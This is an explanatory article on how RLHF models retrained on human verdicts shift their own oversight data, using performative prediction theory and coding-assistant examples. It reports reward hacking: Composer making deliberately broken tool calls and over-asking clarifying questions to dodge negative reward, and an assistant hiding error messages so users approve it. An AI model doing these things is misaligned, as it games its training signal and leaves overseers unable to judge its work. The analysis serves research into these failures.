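# How models trained on oversight data change what their overseers later judge

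## Oversight data, retraining and performative prediction

Companies that build AI models train them partly on human judgement. A person, called an *overseer*, marks an answer good or bad, picks the better of two, or corrects it. Each judgement is a *verdict*. The company stores these verdicts as *oversight data* and later adjusts the model to fit them. A *case* is any request or situation on which an overseer has to give a verdict. The model in training is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward) for a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for each input.

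A company that collected verdicts once, on a fixed set of outputs, would face the familiar statistical problem of predicting those verdicts as well as possible. Often the company then deploys the model trained on this first batch, has overseers judge its outputs, and trains the next version on their verdicts. Each version therefore helps to make its successor's training data. The first verdicts shape the outputs that overseers judge next, and the requests may change as well, since people ask different things of a different tool. Over many rounds, the data could drift toward whatever the model makes easy to approve, correct or not.

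### One turn of the loop in a coding assistant

Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function in a code editor, and the editor's assistant suggests a few lines that open and read a file. The programmer either presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing, and the editor logs the outcome.

Even logging a programmer's responses requires choosing what counts as acceptance or rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of such a loop, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. If someone takes eleven seconds to read a suggestion and then likes it, the log still records a rejection. An accepted edit is recorded as accepted even if it contains a bug that surfaces a week later.

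The company then trains a new version on the log, making edits like the accepted ones more probable and the rest less probable, and tests the result. GitHub, which runs the Copilot assistant, trains dozens of candidate models a month and puts every new model through offline tests, use by its own staff, and experiments that compare versions on live users. The version that passes is released to programmers, which completes one cycle of the loop. A cycle can take months, but *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports cycles of about two hours at the code-editor company Cursor.

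The suggestions programmers see in the second turn depend on what they did in the first. Suppose they accepted short edits readily but let long ones lapse because they couldn't read forty lines in ten seconds, not because they judged them worse. The new version suggests more short edits. The second log then holds thousands of verdicts on short edits and very few on long ones, so the third version has almost no data for learning when a long edit would have been better.

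### Training on human feedback in three steps

The standard way to turn verdicts into a better policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that good examples are expensive and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

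Developers first collect comparisons, in which an overseer sees two outputs for the same case and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check the latest sources. The overseer preferred the second answer. The verdict does not record whether the correct name or the added caution was the reason, and a model trained on many verdicts like it may learn to produce either.

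In the second step the developers fit a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a case $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, links the scores to the verdicts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_0)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

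The left side is the probability that the overseer prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. The scores therefore rank outputs against each other, but no fixed score marks an output as "good enough".

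The third step trains the policy $\pi$ to produce outputs with high scores. A policy with no other constraint tends to move toward outputs that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a chosen starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this step:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

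The second term is the *KL penalty*. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's outputs, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives some output one time in a hundred and the new policy gives it one time in ten. The log ratio is then about 2.3, so with $\tau=0.1$ that output needs an extra 0.23 points of score to offset the penalty. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, so it is the same for a shift toward accuracy as for an equally large shift toward flattery.

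RLinf's loop skips the reward model and uses the programmer's decision to accept or reject directly as the reward. Many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human verdicts, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a different work from the survey of the same title. The book puts the cost of good human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and describes the balance of human and AI verdicts behind the latest models as unknown.

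### Why developers collect fresh verdicts

The third step makes the reward model from the second less reliable. The reward model learned from verdicts on the starting policy's outputs, but as training proceeds, it has to score outputs unlike those. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how the policy then overfits to the reward model's quirks, getting high scores without a matching gain in what people wanted. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs an *inconsistent* estimate for the later policy, which means that it need not approach the right values however many verdicts on those outputs developers collect.

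The obvious remedy is to have overseers judge what the policy produces now. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did this, fitting the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it, each time on all the judgements collected so far. Fresh judgements were important for summarising text but not for the simpler tasks of writing in a given style, which suggests that the need for them grows with how much the policy has to change.

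In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe updating their reward models and policies roughly every week. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. In each round, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its outputs, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new policies. To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, they trained two policies with identical settings. One relied on about 44,000 comparisons from early models. The other relied on a mixture of the same total size, with a third of the comparisons from the repeated rounds and another third from outputs preselected by an early reward model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred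 the second policy.

This result is decent evidence that fresh verdicts help, but crowdworkers supplied both the training signal and the final judgement, so a policy that had only become better at pleasing crowdworkers would also have won the comparison. Bai and colleagues raised a different worry, that RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's outputs and so also narrows a record made up of the latest policy's outputs. To counter this, they deployed several snapshots of the model at once, which they describe as a partial fix.

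Repeated rounds of collecting judgments and retraining have since become common. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites the projects behind Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2 as demonstrations that these rounds considerably improve performance. New judgments keep the reward model current, but they also make the oversight data depend on the policy, because overseers produce each new batch by judging what the last policy did.

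### Predictions that change their own data

In machine learning, the theory of performative prediction deals with data that change in response to the model. A prediction is *performative* when making it changes the thing it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", does something by being spoken.

A navigation app's forecast can make itself wrong. After a concert, the app predicts that a small country road will be faster than the half-blocked main road, hundreds of drivers take the country road, and it jams. Recommendations tend to fulfil themselves. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, and the visitor watches it partly because it was on top. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) lists chatbots and AI assistants among the systems with such effects. Either effect could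 plausibly occur in oversight. Programmers who grow used to an assistant may approve its edits with little scrutiny, while programmers who have just spent an afternoon on one of its bugs may reject good edits for a week.

Economists were the first to study this problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast will still come true after publication if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

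*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning. Ordinary supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution of data. The paper replaces that fixed distribution with a *distribution map* $D(\cdot)$, which takes a model's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) and returns $D(\theta)$, the distribution of data that arises once somebody deploys that model. If $D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$, the setup reduces to ordinary supervised learning. Wolf and colleagues note that repeated RLHF fits this scheme. Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, and the reward model determines the policy, which determines the outputs that overseers judge next.

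The map can vary even when nobody is gaming anything. In the driving example, the drivers only want to get home, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use it in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* to separate performativity from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The basic framework makes a strong simplification by assuming that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This leaves out the habits of human overseers. Later versions of the theory add a state that carries over from round to round.

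### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, the size of the error that model $\theta$ makes on a data point $z$. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The parameter appears twice, once in the error and once in the data. *Retraining* handles only the first appearance. It takes the data that the current model $\theta_t$ produced, treats them as fixed, fits the next model to them, deploys it, and repeats:

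$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\ell(z;\theta)$. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model when the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

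To show that the two can differ, they use a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a coding assistant that displays, beside each edit, its predicted chance of acceptance. Suppose that programmers accept 65% of renamings and 35% of rewrites when no prediction is displayed. The model predicts $0.5+\theta$ for renamings and $0.5-\theta$ for rewrites. Seeing the prediction sways programmers somewhat, so they accept $0.5+0.15+0.25\,\theta$ of renamings and $0.5-0.15-0.25\,\theta$ of rewrites. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the verdict, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

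A model fitted to the original verdicts has $\theta=0.15$. Once it is on screen, the share of renamings that programmers accept rises to 68.75%, so the next fit gives $\theta=0.1875$. The one after that gives about 0.197, and the sequence settles at 0.2, where the model predicts 70% acceptance and programmers accept 70%. However, the performative risk is $0.25-0.3\,\theta+0.5\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=0.3$.

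| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted acceptance of renamings | Actual acceptance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the original verdicts | 0.15 | 65% | 68.75% | 0.21625 |
| Performatively stable | 0.20 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.30 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though it is wrong by 7.5 percentage points. Its exaggerated number leads programmers to give more lopsided verdicts, which are easier to predict. The part of the loss that comes from unpredictability falls from 0.210 to about 0.199, while the exaggeration adds only about 0.006. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, which lowers the loss by changing the data, as opposed to learning, which lowers it by predicting the existing data better. If the company deployed the optimal model and then retrained as usual, the next fit would be 0.225, and later fits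 would return to 0.2.

The loss in this example measures how well a model predicts acceptance, so a model can be stable or optimal while the code it helps produce is poor. A developer can check stability by collecting data under the deployed model, refitting, and seeing whether the parameters move. Checking optimality requires the data that other models would have produced, which a developer can't get without deploying those models or learning the distribution map some other way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data collected there give no reason to change the model, though a model with a smaller loss may exist.

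## The oversight loop written as a formula

The distribution map $D(\theta)$ lumps together everything that happens between the release of a model and the storage of a verdict. Splitting it into steps makes it possible to ask where along the way the model has any influence. Let $x$ be the case, $y$ the policy's output, $s$ what the overseer gets to see, and $v$ the verdict. The probability of one entry in the oversight data is then a product of four factors:

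$$D(\theta)(x,y,s,v)=P(x\mid\theta)\;\cdot\;\pi(y\mid x,\theta)\;\cdot\;P(s\mid x,y,\theta)\;\cdot\;h(v\mid s).$$

In the coding assistant, $x$ is the unfinished file, $y$ is the edit the policy proposes, $s$ is what the editor displays of that edit, including any label beside it, and $v$ records whether the programmer pressed Tab. If overseers compare two outputs, $y$ is the pair.

Any joint probability can be factored into a chain like this, so the formula's only real assumption is in the last factor, where the verdict depends on $s$ alone. An overseer can't react to a line of code that never appeared on the screen. If she runs the code before judging it, the result is part of $s$.

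Suppose 20% of cases call for a function that reads a file, and the policy answers 30% of these with a long edit. Suppose also that the editor folds half of the long edits to show only their first few lines, and programmers accept 60% of the folded ones. These accepted, folded edits make up $0.2\times0.3\times0.5\times0.6$, or 1.8%, of the log. If the next version of the policy writes long edits in only 10% of the file-reading cases, their share drops to 0.6%, even though programmers judge exactly as before.

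### Which factors depend on the model

The policy factor depends on $\theta$ by definition. The case factor $P(x)$ also depends on $\theta$ once users choose what to ask. A developer can keep $P(x)$ constant by drawing every case from a fixed list of prompts, as Wolf and colleagues do in their simulations.

One way a model can affect what overseers see is through its output. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can discard the error messages. The user then sees a clean log and has to guess whether the installation worked. The paper represents what the user sees with an *observation kernel*, a fixed rule that gives the probability of each observation for each true state of affairs, and the user's guess about what they can't see with a *belief model*. In the four-part formula, $h$ includes both that guess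 and the user's preferences. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success will reward the assistant for hiding errors, even though the kernel is the same for every policy.

The model can also directly change what the overseer sees. If it writes a summary of its work, or if the editor displays its predicted chance of acceptance, the overseer can see different things from two models that propose the same edit. Lang and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment.

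Changes in the first three factors alter what overseers are asked to judge, and changes in $h$ alter how they judge it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of work on performative prediction, uses the standard names for this pair: *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift* and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes *concept shift*. The distinction is clean only if the company records $s$. Many logs would hold just the case, the output and the verdict, and there the visible approval rate is an average over framings:

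$$P(v\mid x,y,\theta)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid x,y,\theta)\,h(v\mid s).$$

Suppose that programmers accept a certain edit 40% of the time when it appears alone and 70% of the time when the assistant labels it "high confidence". If one version of the assistant labels 20% of such edits and the next labels 80%, acceptance rises from 46% to 64%, even though $h$ has not changed. An analyst with no record of the labels would conclude that programmers had become more lenient.

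Overseers' standards may also change for real. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent a user's taste as a list of weights $w_t$ on features such as tone or topic. The user picks among several outputs, with a higher probability for those whose features match the weights, and each round of exposure pulls the weights toward $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$, the average features of the new model's outputs:

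$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}.$$

If a user starts out indifferent to brevity (weight 0) and keeps seeing outputs that average 0.8 on it, then with $\beta=0.1$ the user's weight on brevity rises to 0.08 after one round and about 0.52 after ten. Wei and colleagues assume this rule and do not estimate it from people. They cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. That makes some drift plausible but gives little idea of how fast it would happen in a paid overseer who works from written guidelines.

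Once $h$ has a memory, the current model alone no longer determines the data. Two companies could deploy the same model and collect different verdicts because their overseers had spent the past year with different predecessors. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the usual fix, a *transition map* $\mathrm{Tr}(\theta,Q)$ that takes the deployed model and the previous data distribution $Q$ and returns the next distribution. If a developer leaves one model in place long enough, the data may settle at a limit that depends only on that model (a weight of 0.8 in the brevity example), and this limit can serve as $D(\theta)$. A company on a two-hour training cycle would retrain long before the data settled.

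### Taking the policy or the reward model as θ

Performative risk needs a model that makes errors and also shapes the data. RLHF has two candidates.

Wolf and colleagues optimize the reward model, which affects the data because its scores are used to train the policy whose outputs are judged. The loss on each comparison is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{win}})-r(x,y_{\text{lose}})\big)$, which is large when the reward model gave the winner a low chance of winning. A performatively optimal reward model is therefore the one that best predicts verdicts on the outputs of its own policy.

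Wolf and colleagues liken this to *strategic classification*, the branch of the theory in which people adapt to a scoring rule. A loan applicant changes the details that a bank scores until further changes would cost more than they gain. In RLHF the policy corresponds to the applicant, and the KL penalty corresponds to the applicant's costs. One difference is that a slightly different reward model can produce a very different policy, so Wolf and colleagues doubt that the standard convergence theorem applies.

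Taking the policy as $\theta$ suits loops without a reward model, such as the one RLinf documents. A policy does not predict verdicts, so the loss cannot measure prediction error. If the loss is 1 for a rejected output and 0 for an accepted one, the performative risk is the rejection rate. A policy can lower that rate by writing better code or by shifting the log toward cases and framings that programmers accept more readily.

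Under a KL penalty the choice matters less than it seems, because each reward function has exactly one best policy, and that policy reveals the reward function almost completely:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for case $x$ add up to one. It is the same for every output to that case, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. For example, if $\tau=0.1$ and training raised one output's probability from 1% to 10% and cut another's from 50% to 25%, their log ratios are about 2.3 and −0.69. The first output's score is then about 0.3 points higher, so the policy implicitly predicts that overseers prefer it to the second 57% of the time. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues,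 2024) uses this equivalence to replace the reward model with the policy. The equivalence is exact only if training finds the best policy for the given rewards, and actual training runs stop short of that.

### PARL and the nested problem

Two years before Wolf and colleagues made the link to performative prediction, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, had stated the same dependence as a *bilevel* problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one nested inside it. The outer problem chooses reward parameters $\nu$ that predict verdicts well. The inner problem finds the best policy $\theta^*(\nu)$ for those rewards. With $v=1$ if the overseer prefers $y_0$ and $v=0$ if she prefers $y_1$, it reads:

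$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{(v,y_0,y_1)\sim\rho(\theta^*(\nu))}\big[v\log P_\nu(y_0\succ y_1)+(1-v)\log P_\nu(y_1\succ y_0)\big],\qquad \theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,r_\nu(y).$$

The parameters $\nu$ determine the predictions $P_\nu$ and, through the policy, also affect the distribution $\rho$ from which the comparisons are drawn. Chakraborty and colleagues criticize earlier methods for collecting comparisons from the current policy and then fitting the reward model as if those comparisons did not depend on $\nu$. They wanted better robot controllers, and their corrected method needed up to 63% fewer samples in simulated control tasks.

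PARL writes the sampling distribution as $h(v\mid y_0,y_1)\,P(y_0;\theta^*(\nu))\,P(y_1;\theta^*(\nu))$. Of the factors in the four-part formula, only the policy changes here. The starting situations come from a fixed distribution, the overseer sees everything that the robot did, and her standards never change. The later experiments in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) keep this simplification, replacing the overseer with a script that always selects the behaviour with the higher true reward. Exposure to a model cannot change the script's standards, so these results apply to only one of the ways a model could shift its oversight data.

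### Learning and steering

Write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D)$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from a distribution $D$, so that $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))$. Let $\theta_t$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ a candidate to replace it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add and subtract the candidate's loss on the current data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_t))+\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_t))\big].$$

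The identity is true by construction. Learning lowers the first term, and steering lowers the bracket. Subtracting $\mathrm{PR}(\theta_t)$ from both sides turns the identity into an account of what changed between versions:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)-\mathrm{PR}(\theta_t)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_t))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta_t,D(\theta_t))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_t))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

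A developer can compute the learning part before release by testing both versions on verdicts already collected, but can compute the steering part only after the new version is in use, because the necessary data don't exist until then.

Suppose a reward model mispredicts 5% of verdicts on plain cases, where most overseers would agree, and 30% on contested ones, where they often disagree. With 70% plain and 30% contested cases, its overall error is $0.7\times5\%+0.3\times30\%=12.5\%$. The next version picks the same winner in every comparison, but it gives cautious answers a larger lead on contested questions. The policy trained on its scores hedges more, users take their contested questions elsewhere, and the mix shifts to 90% plain and 10% contested. If the error rates within each group stay the same, overall error falls to $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times30\%=7.5\%$, and the entire five-point drop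 comes from steering rather than learning.

In the four-part formula the overall figure moved because $P(x\mid\theta)$ did. Kehrenberg and colleagues list a distribution map of this type, taken from research on fairness between groups, in which a model changes the proportions of two groups and leaves the members of each as they were. Two variations on the example, one with a better reward model and one with a worse, bring out why the overall figure is a poor guide:

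| Reward model | Error on plain cases | Error on contested cases | Overall at 70/30 | Overall at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 30% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Better on contested cases | 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Worse on contested cases | 5% | 45% | 17.0% | 9.0% |

If a company moved from the top left figure (12.5%) to the bottom right one (9.0%), its overall error would fall by more than a quarter even though its reward model got considerably worse at the hard cases. In the middle row, cutting the contested error from 30% to 20% lowers overall error by three points under the old mix but by only one point under the new. A developer who watches overall error therefore has less incentive to work on contested cases once they have become rare.

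Nobody has to intend any steering for it to occur, because each release in ordinary retraining changes the data anyway. Methods in the line of PARL go further and optimise this effect. If only the policy factor depends on $\theta$, the slope of the performative risk has two terms, which *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) derives for overseers who rank whole lists of outputs:

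$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

The left term improves predictions on the current outputs. Moving against the right term steers the outputs in small steps by making high-loss outputs less probable and low-loss ones more probable. Ding and colleagues add this term on purpose. They argue that it makes the policy generate more diverse pairs of answers and so explore better. It may, but the model learns little from a pair whose verdict it already predicts confidently. In one of their tests on a small language model, a version with the added term improved the win rate by 11.4% over standard training, with GPT-4 as the judge. That version also trained partly on freshly generated answers, so the figure does not isolate the steering term's effect.

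### Failures and drifts that lie outside the loop

A reward model that a developer fits only once can fail on a later policy's outputs without any loop. The policy $\pi(y\mid x,\theta)$ changes, but overseers give no new verdicts, so the oversight data stay the same. Suppose the reward model mispredicts 10% of verdicts on the starting policy's outputs and 25% on the later policy's. The developer has overseers judge the later outputs, refits the model, and brings the error back down to 10%. This repairs the original failure but also closes the loop, because the new batch contains only outputs from the later policy and lacks the kinds that policy had stopped producing.

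The data may also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. A new release of a programming language changes what programmers ask for, and a new house style changes which edits they accept. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes *intrinsic drift* and those that a model causes *performative drift*. Both can occur at once, and ordinary drift detectors, which check whether incoming data still look like earlier data, cannot tell them apart.

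*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found in simulations that drifts with different causes leave different patterns in the data. For example, accuracy can fall while the distribution of inputs stays the same. In oversight data, that pattern would suggest that $h$ had changed, but it would not show whether overseers had grown used to the model or had received new guidelines.

Separating the two sources takes a comparison between models at the same moment. Let $D_t(\theta)$ be the data that model $\theta$ would produce in period $t$, so that the map itself can change with the world. The total change from one period to the next is then

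$$D_t(\theta_t)-D_{t-1}(\theta_{t-1})=\underbrace{D_t(\theta_t)-D_t(\theta_{t-1})}_{\text{caused by the model}}+\underbrace{D_t(\theta_{t-1})-D_{t-1}(\theta_{t-1})}_{\text{caused by the world}}.$$

Suppose contested cases fall from 30% to 10% of the log after a release, but still make up 24% of cases from a random group of users who kept the old version. Outside changes then account for 6 of the 20 percentage points, and the new model for the other 14. This estimate is wrong to the extent that the new version also affects people who still use the old one, for instance through colleagues or shared code.

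## How the model changes which cases overseers see

A coding assistant can generate an edit without displaying it. When it displays nothing, the programmer gives no verdict, and the log does not record her unfinished file as a case. The case factor $P(x\mid\theta)$ can therefore change between versions of the assistant even if programmers type the same things.

### When Cursor's Tab model displays a suggestion

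Tab, the suggestion model in Cursor's editor, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which in September 2025 came to over 400 million requests a day. Jain explains how Cursor trained it to choose when to display something. In the simplest version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for displaying nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, displaying the suggestion earns on average

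$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

which beats displaying nothing only when $p$ exceeds 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the best policy displays the likelier one and holds back the other. Rewards of $1-c$ and $-c$ would set the threshold at any other value $c$. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, because it also takes account of a suggestion's size and of the option to jump elsewhere in the code.

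GitHub's Copilot has also used a threshold, but outside the policy. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot ran a small separate model on 11 features of the situation and skipped the suggestion if that model's score fell below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. One of the features was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, so a single rejection could affect whether she saw the next one. Cursor trains the threshold into the policy itself, so each update can change which suggestions programmers see.

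Once the policy has stopped displaying some kind of edit, it may be slow to start again. Let $q$ be the probability that it displays an edit of that kind, and write $q=\sigma(u)$, where training adjusts the number $u$. The average reward is $q\,(p-0.25)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{du}\,q\,(p-0.25)=q\,(1-q)\,(p-0.25).$$

Suppose that programmers used to accept 10% of rewrites, so the policy learned to display them only 1% of the time. The model has since improved, and programmers would now accept 60%. The slope is $0.0099\times0.35$, or about 0.0035. If the policy displayed rewrites half the time, the slope would be 25 times as large. At $q=0$ the slope is zero, and no verdict can correct the policy unless the company displays some rewrites at random. A real network shares parameters across cases, so verdicts on other edits may help, but this isn't guaranteed.

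### What a higher accept rate can mean

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$. For example, if the old model displayed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would display 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

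Programmers benefit from getting the same number of useful suggestions with 200 fewer interruptions, even if the suggested code is no better. Jain notes that wrong suggestions distract people, and that even a perfect model should sometimes display nothing, because the available information does not always determine what a programmer will do next. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* uses the motto "Silence is better than noise" to make the same case for automated code review.

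The two figures don't show whether the code improved. In the invented numbers below, half of the old model's suggestions are hard edits and half are easy ones. Programmers accept 15% of the hard edits and 45% of the easy ones.

| Model | Hard edits displayed | Hard edits accepted | Easy edits displayed | Easy edits accepted | Overall accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 500 | 75 (15%) | 500 | 225 (45%) | 30% |
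| Better edits, same mix | 395 | 76 (19%) | 395 | 227 (57%) | 38% |
| Same edits, fewer hard ones | 175 | 26 (15%) | 615 | 277 (45%) | 38% |

Both lower rows fit Cursor's figures. In the bottom row, the model has improved only at picking its cases, and the next round of training gets 175 verdicts on hard edits instead of the 500 the old model would have supplied. The actual change was probably a mixture of the two, but Jain gives no breakdown by difficulty.

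Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, a post by the vendor of a competing assistant, objects that an accept rate can look good because a tool attempts fewer suggestions. It proposes counting the characters of code a tool contributes per opportunity to suggest something, which would expose a tool that displays very little. Programmers accept 303 suggestions in both of the two lower rows, so this count would separate them only if hard edits were longer than easy ones. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports accepted and retained characters (up 20%) alongside the accept rate (up 12%). The added measure indicates whether programmers kept the code, but not how hard it was to write.

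### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions in Composer

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it edits files and runs commands for a user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training it on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. It reports two failures, but both accounts are the company's own and neither includes the number of tasks affected.

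One failure involved *tool calls*, the structured instructions a model uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because an invalid call never led to a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

Tab's rewards can illustrate the incentive. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time, for an average reward of −0.15, while a broken call contributes nothing. Training makes genuine attempts less likely, and because probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more likely. If a broken call had a reward of −0.25, the genuine attempt would be the better choice again.

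In the other failure, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the edit rate, but Jackson and colleagues do not describe the new formula.

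One possible fix is to subtract a small penalty $k$ from the reward for each question. On Tab's scale, editing then beats asking when $p-0.25>-k$, so a penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold for editing from 25% to 15%. The right penalty depends on how much an unnecessary question inconveniences the user. A programmer who is typing hasn't asked Tab for anything and loses little if it displays nothing. But someone who has given Composer a task is waiting for the result, and a reward of zero for not attempting the task doesn't account for that wait.

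In both failures, Cursor treated a missing verdict as neutral, and the policy could make verdicts go missing. Jackson and colleagues are fairly optimistic about such problems. They argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. That holds only if the users' displeasure reaches the training data. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, and it noticed the questions only because the edit rate fell.

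### Which missing verdicts carry information

Several teams have had the same problem when automatic graders replace people. Training runs usually cap the length of an answer, and an answer that hits the cap has no final result to grade. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that discarding such answers made them more common, while giving them a negative reward reduced repetition. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise reports that counting them as failures made answers more concise and preserved the gains from later training. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a small model collapsed into malformed tool calls after about 40 training steps, and the remedy was to end each such attempt immediately and score it as a format violation.

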